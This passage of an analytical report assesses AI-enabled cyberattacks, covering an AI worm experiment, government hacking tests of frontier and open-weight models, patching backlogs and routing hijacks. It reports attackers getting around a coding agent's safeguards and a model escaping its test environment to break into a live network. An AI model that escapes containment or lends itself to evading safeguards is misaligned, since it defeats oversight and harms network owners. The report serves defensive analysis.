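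Outside the laboratory, the worm would have to steal its GPUs, which the paper presents it as able to do. In the main runs, the researchers supplied them. They tested the theft separately, giving the worm administrator access in advance, and it set up a working copy of the model in 22 of 32 attempts. So the evidence for a self-sustaining worm comes from two experiments that nobody has yet combined. The model also needs a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Cloud companies have millions of these, but a water utility or a small clinic probably has none. Copies of the worm there would have to send requests to a machine outside the network, and an owner who blocked that traffic would leave them unable to plan an attack.

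This worm took five days to infect half of a small network, which gives defenders far longer to react than the few minutes they had with Slammer. It also did not hide its activity, and it left consistent traces that monitoring software could look for. Guan and colleagues expect both advantages to shrink as models get faster and attackers use them to cover their tracks. That seems right, but for now these advantages mean that the danger is concentrated in networks that nobody monitors.

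### What the strongest models can do

The model in the worm was small and about a year old. The evidence on the most capable models comes from a few real intrusions and from tests on simulated networks.

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that attackers had used its coding agent in a large espionage campaign. According to Guan and colleagues' summary, the attackers got around the agent's safeguards, and it then carried out 80–90% of the operation by itself, from scouting targets to extracting data. People stepped in at only four to six decision points per campaign. The attackers directed the agent from outside, so it was not a worm, but it eased the shortage of skilled labour that Murphy and Stone think protected most organisations. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that an attacker who can try thousands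 of targets cheaply makes money even if most attempts fail, so small and obscure systems become worth attacking.

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) lists two later cases. In July 2026 an AI model found new vulnerabilities, escaped from its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network. By mid-August, suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country. Booz Allen is a consultancy that sells cyber services to the US government, and it does not detail the reports behind the August case.

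Tests allow cleaner comparisons between models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has built simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in capability the institute has observed.

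Instead of releasing Mythos Preview to the public, Anthropic gave it to selected organisations to help them secure their software. For $v$, such models' ability to exploit known flaws matters more than their ability to discover new ones, though much of the debate is about discovery. This is because most real attacks, as Guan and colleagues point out, use known flaws and poor configurations, and the hard part for the attacker is making an exploit work on the target machine.

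The Last Ones is a weakly defended network, so Mythos Preview's success there did not show whether good security would have stopped it. AISI's next major test came closer to answering this. It used Zero Energy, a range that follows many recommended practices and has no deliberately planted way in. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models broke through in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor.

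These results call for caution. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions should be less useful to an attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a set-up error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching.

Even with those allowances, the result counts against a simple version of the claim about weak security. Competent people had secured this network, and the same AI action still continued. The network had nobody to notice the intrusion. An intrusion that lasts 15 hours gives a security team time to intervene, if one is monitoring the network.

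Careful configuration no longer guarantees a low $v$ against the best models, so defenders have to rely more on keeping $n$ low. With $v$ at 40%, an outbreak dies out only if each infected machine reaches fewer than 2.5 others before somebody isolates it. If $v$ approached 100%, that limit would fall toward one. On a network where every desktop can contact every other, an infected machine can reach far more than that.

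### What restricting models can achieve

A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, refuse requests and close accounts. An attacker may evade these controls for a while, as happened in the 2025 espionage campaign. But the company could stop a worm that depended on its model by cutting off the worm's access. Nobody can cut off access to an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The benefit of restricting a model therefore depends on how soon an open-weight model can do the same things.

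AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks and the seven-month figure from AISI's cyber ranges, on which it had less data. The leading open model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, roughly matched closed models from February 2026 on the short tasks and from November 2025 on the ranges. Safeguards hardly hindered the testing. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, sometimes refused a task, AISI asked again. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models' abilities because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

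In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores on its cybersecurity index. GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model at the time, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview scored 165, and the best closed models had reached 171. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests. The lag in cybersecurity seems longer than the lag in general ability, which Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts at 93 days for the best open model in December.

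A lag of a few months can still mean a wide gap in ability when models improve this fast. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 32.2% in July in a British and American government assessment, while top US models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October and closed much of that gap.

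Before releasing the weights of K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training data to make it worse at writing working exploits. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) called Moonshot's account of this frank and unusual for a model launch, but noted that outsiders could not check the company's figures before the weights came out.

Zhuo and colleagues had argued in February that filtering cannot remove the main source of the risk, because a model that reasons well about software and writes good code can construct an attack it has never read about. Training a model to refuse doesn't help much either, since anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away at low cost. An attacker can also restore filtered knowledge with further training or let the model look it up, as the Toronto worm did. Moonshot's filtering still has some value, because many attackers will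 use the model as released, and filtering makes it less useful to them.

AISI tested the filtered model in December. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds it comparable to a closed Anthropic model from June, which is consistent with the earlier lag. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that Kimi completed the attack on one simulated company network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two of ten. A difference that small means little, but the models are clearly in the same class, so Kimi can still attack capably after the filtering. Kimi refused nothing, and each successful attack cost about $42. Neither model got through Zero Energy. In June, the US government had ordered Anthropic under export controls to bar foreign nationals from Mythos, but by November anyone in the world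 could download a comparable model.

The lag is longer for a worm that runs on stolen machines. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Maier, and the new model has the same base. Even at four bits per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes and need about 18 GPUs of the type the Toronto worm used, whereas that worm needed only one. An attacker can rent that much hardware and direct intrusions from it, but the operation then has a central point that somebody can shut down. Small models are also improving. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 estimate that models able to run on consumer hardware match the general performance of the frontier within a year or less.

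Sources disagree about how much a delay of this length helps. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that it was already too late to keep these abilities in safe hands. AISI treats the gap as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tools without safeguards. AISI's view is more convincing, provided that defenders use the time. A software company can fix a product within several months, but its users often take longer to install the fix, as WannaCry's victims did.

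The machine learning researcher Nathan Lambert doubts that the danger was so great. In Lambert (2026), *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, he revisits his earlier claim that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had become open-weight in April. He had pointed to GLM-5.3, a model he considered as capable as Mythos, which had been available for over a month with little public evidence of new harm. After "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software, he largely stands by his view but is now nervous about it.

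His best argument is that an exploit is only one of several things that have to go right before an attacker does serious damage. This reasoning underlies the chain of probabilities $p_1$ to $p_4$, and it is a fair reply to anyone who expected immediate collapse. But his evidence is thin. GLM-5.3 scores five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index, so it is not quite the test he thinks it is. A month or two is also a short time for criminals to build the software around a model, and the Toronto experiment suggests that this software matters as much as the model. The NCSC expects open-weight models to gain the abilities of today's closed models in 2027, which would include whatever abilities it took to get through Zero Energy.

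## Patching against exploitation: which is faster

AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. How much they can do in a few months depends on how long it takes to find a flaw, write a patch and install it on every machine that needs it. Attackers try to exploit the flaw before that process is finished, and some now study the patch to work out how.

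### One flaw, from discovery to the last unpatched machine

The programming language PHP runs on the servers behind about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released an emergency update for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider take full control of a server. Researchers at the security firm Wiz, who helped find the flaws, rank them among the most severe "arguably in software history" (quoted in Krebs, 2026, *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today*).

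The underlying mistakes had been in the code for decades. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains one of them. PHP limits how much memory each request may use. If a request hit the limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid.

Researchers found several PHP bugs in 2024 but could not exploit them, so nobody fixed them (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*). In 2026, a team called Calif used AI to help build working exploits. The first delay lasted about two years because the bugs were thought to be harmless, which was a reasonable judgement at the time. Wiz describes the exploit as a chain of steps at the limit of what human researchers could manage, and AI made it much easier to build.

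The next delay was in handling the report. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and paid contractors, one of whom has to read each report and try to reproduce the problem before the team gives a verdict. *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that a shortage of specialists and a habit of deciding by consensus slowed work on one flaw for months.

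The maintainers then held the patch back because publishing it would have alerted attackers. The PHP team, Calif, Wiz and OpenAI first arranged for the largest web hosts to get the fix under embargo. When the flaws' identifiers leaked, the project released the patch publicly earlier than planned.

Installation is the last stage, and it has no definite end. Operating system makers have to package PHP's patch, and hosting companies and site owners then have to install it. The flaws affect every version since PHP 5.4, but the maintainers patched only versions 8.2 to 8.5. Greig (2026), in *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*, quotes their reminder that version 8.1 and older no longer receive updates. Owners of sites running those versions have to upgrade PHP first, which can break the sites' code. Nine days after the release, Whittaker wrote that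 millions of websites and servers were still unpatched.

Attackers were quick, but they achieved less than many people feared. Amazon saw some exploitation before the public release, so a few attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently. On release day, the security firm watchTowr saw people trying out exploits they had written with AI, none of which had worked yet. Whittaker had expected mass break-ins and attributes their absence to the embargo and the difficulty of the exploit. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, began blocking the attack at 3:02 am UTC on release day, which protected sites whose owners had not yet patched.

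Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* that two days after the October release, somebody published another PHP flaw that let outsiders run code, and it had no patch for almost four weeks. The November release fixed seven critical flaws. One of them existed because the PHP2Shell fix was incomplete, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, so owners who had patched promptly in October had to patch again.

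### How a patch gives the flaw away

A patch changes lines of code, and anyone can find those lines by comparing the old version with the new one. If the new version checks the length of some input, the old version probably went wrong when that input was too long. An attacker still has to find a way to reach those lines on a real server and use the error to take control of the machine. This used to require a specialist, which gave defenders some time to install the patch.

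Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, reports the first known case of attackers automating the whole process. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes the system, called exploit_agent, which Google's analysts found on a server that its operator had left exposed. The system used several AI models, some commercial and some running locally. It continuously compared popular web applications before and after each patch, looked for the flaw that the patch had fixed, wrote an exploit and ran it, all without a human decision. Two months earlier, the same analysts had said they had not seen any fully autonomous attack of this kind.

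The server also held data taken from victims, many of them apparently French media, entertainment and education websites. But it held password-guessing scripts too, so the stolen data doesn't prove that the AI-written exploits worked. Riley's account gives no success rate or time from patch to exploit.

In late August, attackers combined two zero-days in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. Once the flaws were public, security researchers used AI models to build working exploits within a day. Four days after disclosure, a campaign began that hit hundreds of organisations. Its exploits were probably also written with AI. At one organisation, the intruder took control of the whole Windows network within minutes.

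In open-source projects, attackers may not have to wait for the release, because developers often discuss and merge a fix in public beforehand. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can build exploits from this public information, which makes embargoes less effective. He proposes patching and releasing faster, which shortens the embargo but leaves users less time to prepare. The PHP project needed months to get its fix to the large hosts.

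Attackers also use AI to find zero-days. In May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first zero-day exploit that the company believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker had planned to use it widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented that. But Google's analysts suspect that attackers find it easier to work from patches, because a patch shows them where to look. Releasing a patch therefore increases the risk to owners who don't install it.

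### Repair times and exploitation times

The best-known figures on patching come from Verizon's annual study of data breaches. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) summarises the latest edition, which covers 2025. The median time to patch rose from 32 days to 43. Exploiting vulnerabilities became the most common way for attackers to get in, accounting for 31% of breaches.

The study examined flaws on a list kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which contains only flaws that attackers are known to have used. Organisations fixed 26% of them. The 43-day median presumably covers only completed repairs, since organisations left most of the flaws unfixed. It therefore makes the typical flaw look better handled than it is.

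Tenable sells software for managing such flaws, so it benefits from alarm about them, but it also contributed its own data. In nearly every product category it examined, more than half of the affected machines still had the listed flaws. Stopping a worm with $R = 2$ would require patching half of the machines, so many organisations fall short even for flaws widely known to be dangerous.

We have data on exploitation for 2026 but no comparable data on repair. In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. In *Google*, a news story about that report, Greig (2026) gives an example from February involving a flaw that an AI agent had found in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four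 days of its disclosure, and five more groups had joined within seven days.

If a typical repair takes 43 days and attackers need four, they have more than five weeks to attack unpatched machines. But such fast exploitation isn't typical. Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August, while CISA had counted more than 67,000 newly published ones by late September. Attackers are therefore known to have used roughly one in 500, though the real share is higher because some attacks go unnoticed. An average time to exploitation across all flaws would mean little, because most flaws are never exploited and zero-days have a negative time, since they are exploited before a patch exists.

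The number of exploited flaws is growing nevertheless. Google counted 127 in all of 2025, so 141 in eight months is a yearly rate about two-thirds higher. According to Google, the rise comes mainly from attackers quickly exploiting dangerous flaws that were already public, and much less from new zero-days. Faster patching would help against most of that increase.

### More reports than anyone can handle

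Disclosures of new vulnerabilities rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. In September, experts expected about 96,000 for the whole year. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the count passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Microsoft's fixes also increased, from 167 flaws in a near-record spring release to 622 in a single July release. A Krebs headline from October puts the number at more than 1,400.

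Finding software flaws now takes little effort, but checking reports of them is still slow. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data transfer program with billions of installations. In Stenberg (2026), *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, he says he stopped paying rewards for bug reports in February because of worthless AI-written reports, some of which described functions that did not exist. Good reports then began arriving in large numbers, and these take longer to check. The curl team needs hours or days to decide whether a report describes a vulnerability, an ordinary bug or neither, while the fix is usually quick. Several people often report the same flaw because they use the same tools.

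Stenberg also quotes an estimate from the firm Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of one large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour per finding, checking them would take one engineer 1,780 hours, most of a working year, and cost $128,000. Checking the findings therefore costs about 400 times as much as producing them, not counting the cost of any fixes.

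A simple queue shows what happens to the backlog. Let $A$ be the number of flaws that arrive per week, $C$ the number the team can fix per week, and $B_0$ the backlog at the start. If $A$ is larger than $C$, the backlog after $t$ weeks is

$$B(t) = B_0 + (A - C)\,t$$

If 60 flaws arrive each week and the team can repair 50, the backlog grows by 10 a week, or 520 a year, with no upper limit. Setting priorities changes which flaws wait but not how many. Suppose 15 of the 60 are urgent. The team fixes those first and then 35 of the other 45, so the 10 left over each week are all less urgent. If AI doubles both kinds of arrivals, 30 flaws a week are urgent and 90 are not. The team can still fix every urgent flaw, but the backlog now grows by 70 a week, or 3,640 a year.

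A backlog of unpatched flaws is tolerable as long as the team knows which ones are urgent. With PHP2Shell, bugs that had looked harmless in 2024 became an emergency two years later because someone found a way to exploit them. Attackers can also combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. As AI gets better at this, a large backlog of supposedly minor flaws becomes more dangerous even if no new ones are added.

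Delays grow even before a team reaches its limit. If flaws arrive at random and some take much longer to fix than others, the simplest queueing model gives an average wait, including the repair itself, of

$$W = \frac{1}{C - A}$$

weeks. A team that can fix 50 a week needs a tenth of a week on average when 40 arrive, but a full week when 49 arrive. An increase of less than a quarter in the number of flaws makes the delay ten times as long. Bank of America's response, according to Hendrix and Faler, was to raise $C$ by bringing in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Claude Mythos had found. Most water utilities and hospitals can't do that.

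Sources disagree about how dangerous the new flaws are. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that half of the vulnerabilities AI discovered let an outsider run code on the victim's machine. Stenberg finds that new flaws tend to be less serious than earlier ones. They may disagree because they looked at different software. Experts have searched curl for flaws for many years, whereas many of the disclosures in Google's data come from a handful of vendors, including a maker of router firmware. Less-studied software probably still has serious flaws that are easy to find.

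### When the repair causes the failure

Patching can itself cause outages. Scribner (2026) reports in *Black October* that governments and companies around the world took websites offline on 21 October because of the PHP flaws. The owners did this deliberately, much as some NHS bodies shut down their email during WannaCry. Quintin (2026) writes in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* that a large percentage of sites went down, but Greig reports hundreds. Greig's figure is more specific, and it is a tiny fraction of the sites that run PHP.

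A flaw in Java, another programming language, appeared in mid-November. Government agencies and about 90% of the largest US companies use Java, so a flaw in it could cause many failures at once. However, the 90% figure is the share of companies that use Java somewhere, not $v$, the share of machines that an attacker can reach and exploit. Hendrix and Faler mention the flaw only briefly and describe no attacks that used it.

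At about the same time, several large organisations had outages. *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026) lists a daylong failure at Microsoft that affected millions of users, a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) order that halted flights across the US for hours, bank outages that disrupted payments, and trouble at Apple and inside the NSA. Hendrix and Faler include JPMorgan Chase among the organisations that had outages. Skinner treats a leak of the bank's customer data as a separate incident.

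Some reporting, including a Wall Street Journal article that Hendrix and Faler cite, suggested that organisations had broken their own systems by patching in a hurry. This is plausible but unproven. US officials said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or malicious, and nobody has confirmed a common cause. The FAA case fits this explanation best, since officials said the problems arose during an upgrade of old equipment, but an upgrade isn't necessarily a security patch. The timing alone is weak evidence, because large organisations have outages in ordinary months too.

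The number of patches would make more outages likely even if nobody became careless. Suppose each patch has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a serious outage somewhere in a company. This figure is invented, but it shows the effect of volume. The chance of at least one outage from $m$ patches is

$$1 - 0.999^m$$

The estimated risk is 15% for Microsoft's 167 patches in the spring, 46% for the 622 in July, and 75% for 1,400. No company runs every Microsoft product, and vendors test many patches together, so the real risk grows more slowly. It still grows unless testing improves as fast as the number of patches increases.

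Faster exploitation also makes it riskier to delay a patch for testing. Suppose a patch has a 1% chance of stopping a hospital's records system if the hospital installs it at once, and a 0.2% chance after a week of testing. If an intrusion would do as much damage as the outage, the week of testing is worthwhile only if the chance of an intrusion during that week is below 0.8%. If the intrusion would do ten times as much damage, the limit is 0.08%. Waiting a week was nearly always safe when attackers needed months to write an exploit, but it may not be when they need four days.

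Installing every update immediately is also risky, as a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike showed in 2024. A sensible compromise is to patch internet-facing machines within hours and to test longer before patching the machines behind them. This works only if the two groups are on separate network segments.

### Will AI favour the defenders?

deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, gives the optimistic view. DeSouza, who runs Google Cloud's security business, expects developers to build AI into their work until code is harder to exploit than ever, after a risky transition. Stenberg gives some support to this. The flaws already existed, so finding and fixing them is good, and the wave will probably slow down eventually.

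A small model shows why a lasting improvement in security could begin with a flood of vulnerability reports. Suppose a program contains 500 undiscovered flaws, people find 2% of the remaining ones each month, and new code adds 10 a month, so the total stays at 500. AI then raises the discovery rate to 20%. In the first month people find 100 flaws instead of 10, which overwhelms the maintainers. If they fix them all, about 80 undiscovered flaws are left after a year, and people find only 16 a month. The total eventually settles at 50.

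The optimists depend on two assumptions here. One is that the discovery rate jumps once and then stays put. If each new generation of models can find flaws that the last one missed, there will be one wave after another, and Stenberg expects both the tools and the number of reports to keep growing. Developers who use AI to write much more code may also add more than 10 flaws a month. (AI may help to write the patches as well, which would raise $C$.)

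Evidence is mixed on whether the surge in patches has peaked. Hendrix and Faler cite a report that Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, saw signs in early November that it had. In the same month, a security executive at Anthropic warned that a "tsunami" was still a few months away and would leave too little time to patch critical infrastructure. So far, the overall count supports the warning. If CISA's figure of 67,000 ran to the end of August, the pace since then has been about 13,000 a month, above August's record. If it ran later, the pace has been even higher. Linux may be further through its backlog than most projects because it has many skilled developers.

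The feared wave of break-ins has not clearly arrived either. The data firm Dataminr questioned in October whether it was coming, and Google's count of exploited flaws has risen much less than the count of published ones. This is evidence against the more extreme warnings. But Google's figures stop in August, and exploit_agent became known only in November.

The other assumption matters more for critical infrastructure. The model covers flaws in the newest version of a program, but attackers break into whatever version is running. A web browser that updates itself is nearly always close to the newest version, so AI should help defenders there within a year or two. When nobody updates a machine, each flaw the maintainers fix is another that attackers can learn about from the patch. This applies to every website still running PHP 8.1 or older. Its owner can replace the software, pay a service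 to filter the traffic, as Cloudflare did in October, or take the site off the internet.

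## Weak points in routing, naming and telephone networks

A fully patched server still depends on networks that other people run. Users need a name lookup, a route and a certificate to reach it, and the engineers who repair it need telephones. The naming, routing and telephone systems date from a time when the few organisations involved could largely trust one another. An attacker who abuses that trust can hijack a service's traffic without finding a flaw in the service's own computers.

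### What each system takes on trust

The domain name system (DNS) turns a name such as example.org into the numerical address a computer needs to reach a website. The computer queries a resolver, a server usually run by the internet provider, and the resolver queries the servers responsible for the name. A plain DNS answer includes no proof of who wrote it, so a resolver can accept a forged one and send its users to the attacker's machine. An incorrect DNS record can do as much harm, because it stops people from reaching a service by name even while the service's servers run normally.

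The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) then determines the path. The internet consists of more than 70,000 separately run networks. Each network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach, and they pass the announcement on. BGP itself has no way to check whether an announcement is true. *Securing Indonesia's Internet* (2025), from APNIC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, calls this "trust by default".

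In a route hijack, a network announces addresses it doesn't hold, while in a route leak it passes a genuine route to a network that should not have received it. For example, a small company that buys internet access from two large providers might repeat one provider's routes to the other. If the providers then send traffic to each other through the company, they may overload its connection. xTom's *What Is BGP Route Leak Detection* (2026) notes that hijacks are often malicious, while leaks nearly always come from a missing filter.

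Certificates are supposed to reveal such diversions. A certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular domain, and a browser warns its user if the server can't prove it has the key. But the authority that issues certificates usually tests only whether the applicant controls the domain, for instance by asking the applicant to put a certain file on the website and then fetching it. The authority finds the website through DNS and BGP, so someone who controls the route can pass the test. Repeating the test from several places on the internet helps only if the false route hasn't reached all of them.

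Telephone networks have their own signalling protocols, mainly Signaling System 7 (SS7) in older networks and Diameter in 4G. Operators around the world use them to exchange messages for finding a phone, connecting a call or delivering a text, and the receiving network does little to check that the sender is entitled to send them. According to EPIC, a US privacy organisation, outsiders can use SS7 to locate a phone, disrupt its service, intercept or block its texts, and redirect or listen to its calls.

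### A route hijack, step by step

On 28 August 2026, somebody hijacked IP addresses used by Softaculous, whose program Virtualizor helps hosting companies manage virtual machines. Kentik's *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor* reconstructs the attack. Softaculous's update server had an address in 162.55.0.0/16, a block announced by the hosting company Hetzner. The number after the slash is how many leading bits the block's 32-bit addresses share. The other 16 bits can vary, so the block has $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ addresses.

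At 20:57 UTC a new route appeared for 162.55.80.0/24, a block of 256 addresses in Hetzner's address space. It probably came from the network of another hosting company, NexonHost. The attacker either had broken into that network or was a customer who exploited gaps in its security.

Routers use the most specific route they have. Nobody else was announcing the smaller block, so any router that accepted the false route sent traffic for those 256 addresses towards NexonHost, however far away the router was. Traffic for the rest of the block went to Hetzner as before.

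The attacker also obtained a valid certificate for Softaculous's domains, presumably because the certificate authority's check for control of the domains reached the attacker's machine instead of the real one. When a hosting company's copy of Virtualizor requested an update, the request also reached the attacker's machine, which presented the certificate and delivered a malicious update. Softaculous says only a small number of installations received it, but each may manage many customers' machines. If Virtualizor had required updates to be signed with a key that only its developer held, it would have rejected the malicious update however the request was routed.

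### What signed routes stop, and what they leave open

The main defence against hijacks is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI). The holder of a block of addresses signs a record of which network, known as the origin, may announce the block and how small a piece of it that network may announce. Other networks can check each route they receive against these records. A route is valid if a record covering its addresses names the same origin and allows a piece that small. It is invalid if records cover its addresses but none matches. If no record covers its addresses, networks normally accept the route.

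The Softaculous hijack passed this check because the attacker put Hetzner's number at the end of the false path, as if Hetzner were the origin, and Hetzner's record allowed any block size from /16 down to /24. If the record had allowed only the /16, the false route would have been invalid, and every network that rejects invalid routes would have dropped it. The attacker could still have announced the whole /16 under Hetzner's number, but that route would have competed with the real one. Since routers generally prefer the shorter of two equally specific paths, the attacker would probably have got only part of the traffic.

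Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026) reports that signed origins covered a record 67.43% of announced blocks on 29 June 2026. Coverage of routes for IPv4, the older and more common type of address, had passed half only in May 2024, according to Madory and Snijders's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (2024).

But a signature protects traffic only where other networks reject invalid routes. *Beyond Origin Validation* (Luciani, 2026) cites a study of more than 28,000 networks in which 36.2% did no checking and only 12.3% had full protection. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) explains that signing carries little risk, whereas a network that rejects invalid routes may drop legitimate traffic because of somebody else's mistake.

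An attack on Orange España in January 2024 showed that this worry is reasonable. The company's password for its address registry, "ripeadmin", was easy to guess, and a hacker found it in a leak of stolen credentials. The hacker then changed the company's signed records so that many of its genuine routes became invalid. Other networks rejected those routes, as they are meant to under RPKI, the system for checking routes against these records, and the company suffered an outage. Kentik (2025) calls it the first use of RPKI checking to shut down a service.

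BGPKIT's *A 2026 BGP Hijack Campaign Against Chinese ISPs* (2026) traces a campaign by two networks from June to October. At first they falsely announced 13 blocks of 256 addresses that belonged to China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom, typically for a few minutes at a time. None of the blocks had a signed origin. Signed origins now cover much more of the carriers' address space, and 12 of the 13 false routes would be invalid today, but forged paths are harder to stop.

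From 19 July the campaign falsified paths instead of origins. One of the networks inserted itself into the path as a supposed provider of the real carrier. The origin was genuine, so RPKI origin validation gave no reason to reject the route. The first day's false paths covered about 1.44 million addresses, compared with 3,328 in the whole earlier phase. BGPKIT at first looked only at origins and concluded that the campaign had ended on 7 July, more than three months too early.

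A newer signed record, ASPA, lists a network's providers and could have exposed both the invented provider in the Chinese case and the false link between NexonHost and Hetzner. But APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) found such records for only about 0.5% of networks. An older protocol, BGPsec, signs every step of the path, but hardly anyone uses it because a single network without it strips out the signatures. ASPA is more promising because it is useful before everyone adopts it. Luciani cites an analysis in which adoption by well-placed networks cut the number of networks affected by leaks by up to 96%.

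A corrupted routing message can cause failures even if it contains no false route. On 20 May 2025, a network in the Asia-Pacific region sent a BGP message with a corrupted optional field. Cisco and Nokia routers discarded the field and kept running, Juniper routers passed it along intact, and Arista routers reset the connection on which it arrived. The global routing system carried more than 150,000 updates within ten seconds, and Starlink, Disney and others lost connections. The mix of brands made the disruption worse because Juniper routers carried the message to distant Arista routers that it might otherwise never have reached.

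An attacker could send such a message deliberately, or flood routers with routes. In IPv6, the newer address system, one ordinary /29 allocation contains $2^{48-29} = 524{,}288$ blocks that its holder could announce separately. The IPv6 routing table has about 219,000 entries, so announcing all these blocks would more than triple its size. Operators limit how many routes they accept from a neighbour, but set the limits loosely to allow for growth. Luciani admits this risk may be overstated, since almost every incident of these kinds so far could have been an accident.

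### Signed names

DNSSEC does for names roughly what RPKI does for routes. The owner of a domain signs its DNS records, and the resolver checks the signatures, as APNIC's *Measuring the use of DNSSEC* (2023) explains. A forged answer fails the check. DNSSEC wouldn't have helped Softaculous, because its name resolved to the right address and only the route was false.

DNSSEC adoption is much lower than RPKI adoption. According to 2025 figures cited by CircleID, 36% of users' queries went through a resolver that checks signatures, but only 7% of domains had a working signature. The first figure depends mostly on internet providers, and the second depends on domain owners. TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026) reports that 10.36% of queries to Cloudflare's public resolver in September 2026 were for signed domains. This share is higher than 7% because people look up some domains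 far more often than others.

A user is protected only if the domain is signed and the resolver checks the signature. If these two conditions were independent, the two query figures would imply that about $0.36 \times 0.10 \approx 4\%$ of queries are protected. By Cloudflare's stricter measure, which also requires the user's side to ask for the signature data, the share is 0.54%. APNIC (2025) surveyed internet providers in March 2025 and found that some were turning DNSSEC checks on while others were turning them off, and several were unsure why they should run them.

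### Telephone signalling and a withheld warning

In June 2022 a report commissioned by CISA concluded that outsiders could "readily" compromise US telephone networks "from anywhere in the world". CISA kept it from the public for four years, until EPIC obtained a redacted copy through a lawsuit. According to Claims Journal's *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (2026), CISA said it had not acted on the report because its technical claims came without the information needed to verify them.

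The industry group CTIA replied that 4G and 5G networks don't use SS7, but that only partly answers the report. EPIC points out that phones on upgraded networks may switch to SS7 for calls and texts, and the report also covers flaws in Diameter. There is also some evidence of real attacks. The digital rights group EFF recounts that Kevin Briggs, then CISA's leading expert on these networks, told the communications regulator that one person in the US had been tracked through SS7 in March 2022, and three more in April.

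### Salt Typhoon

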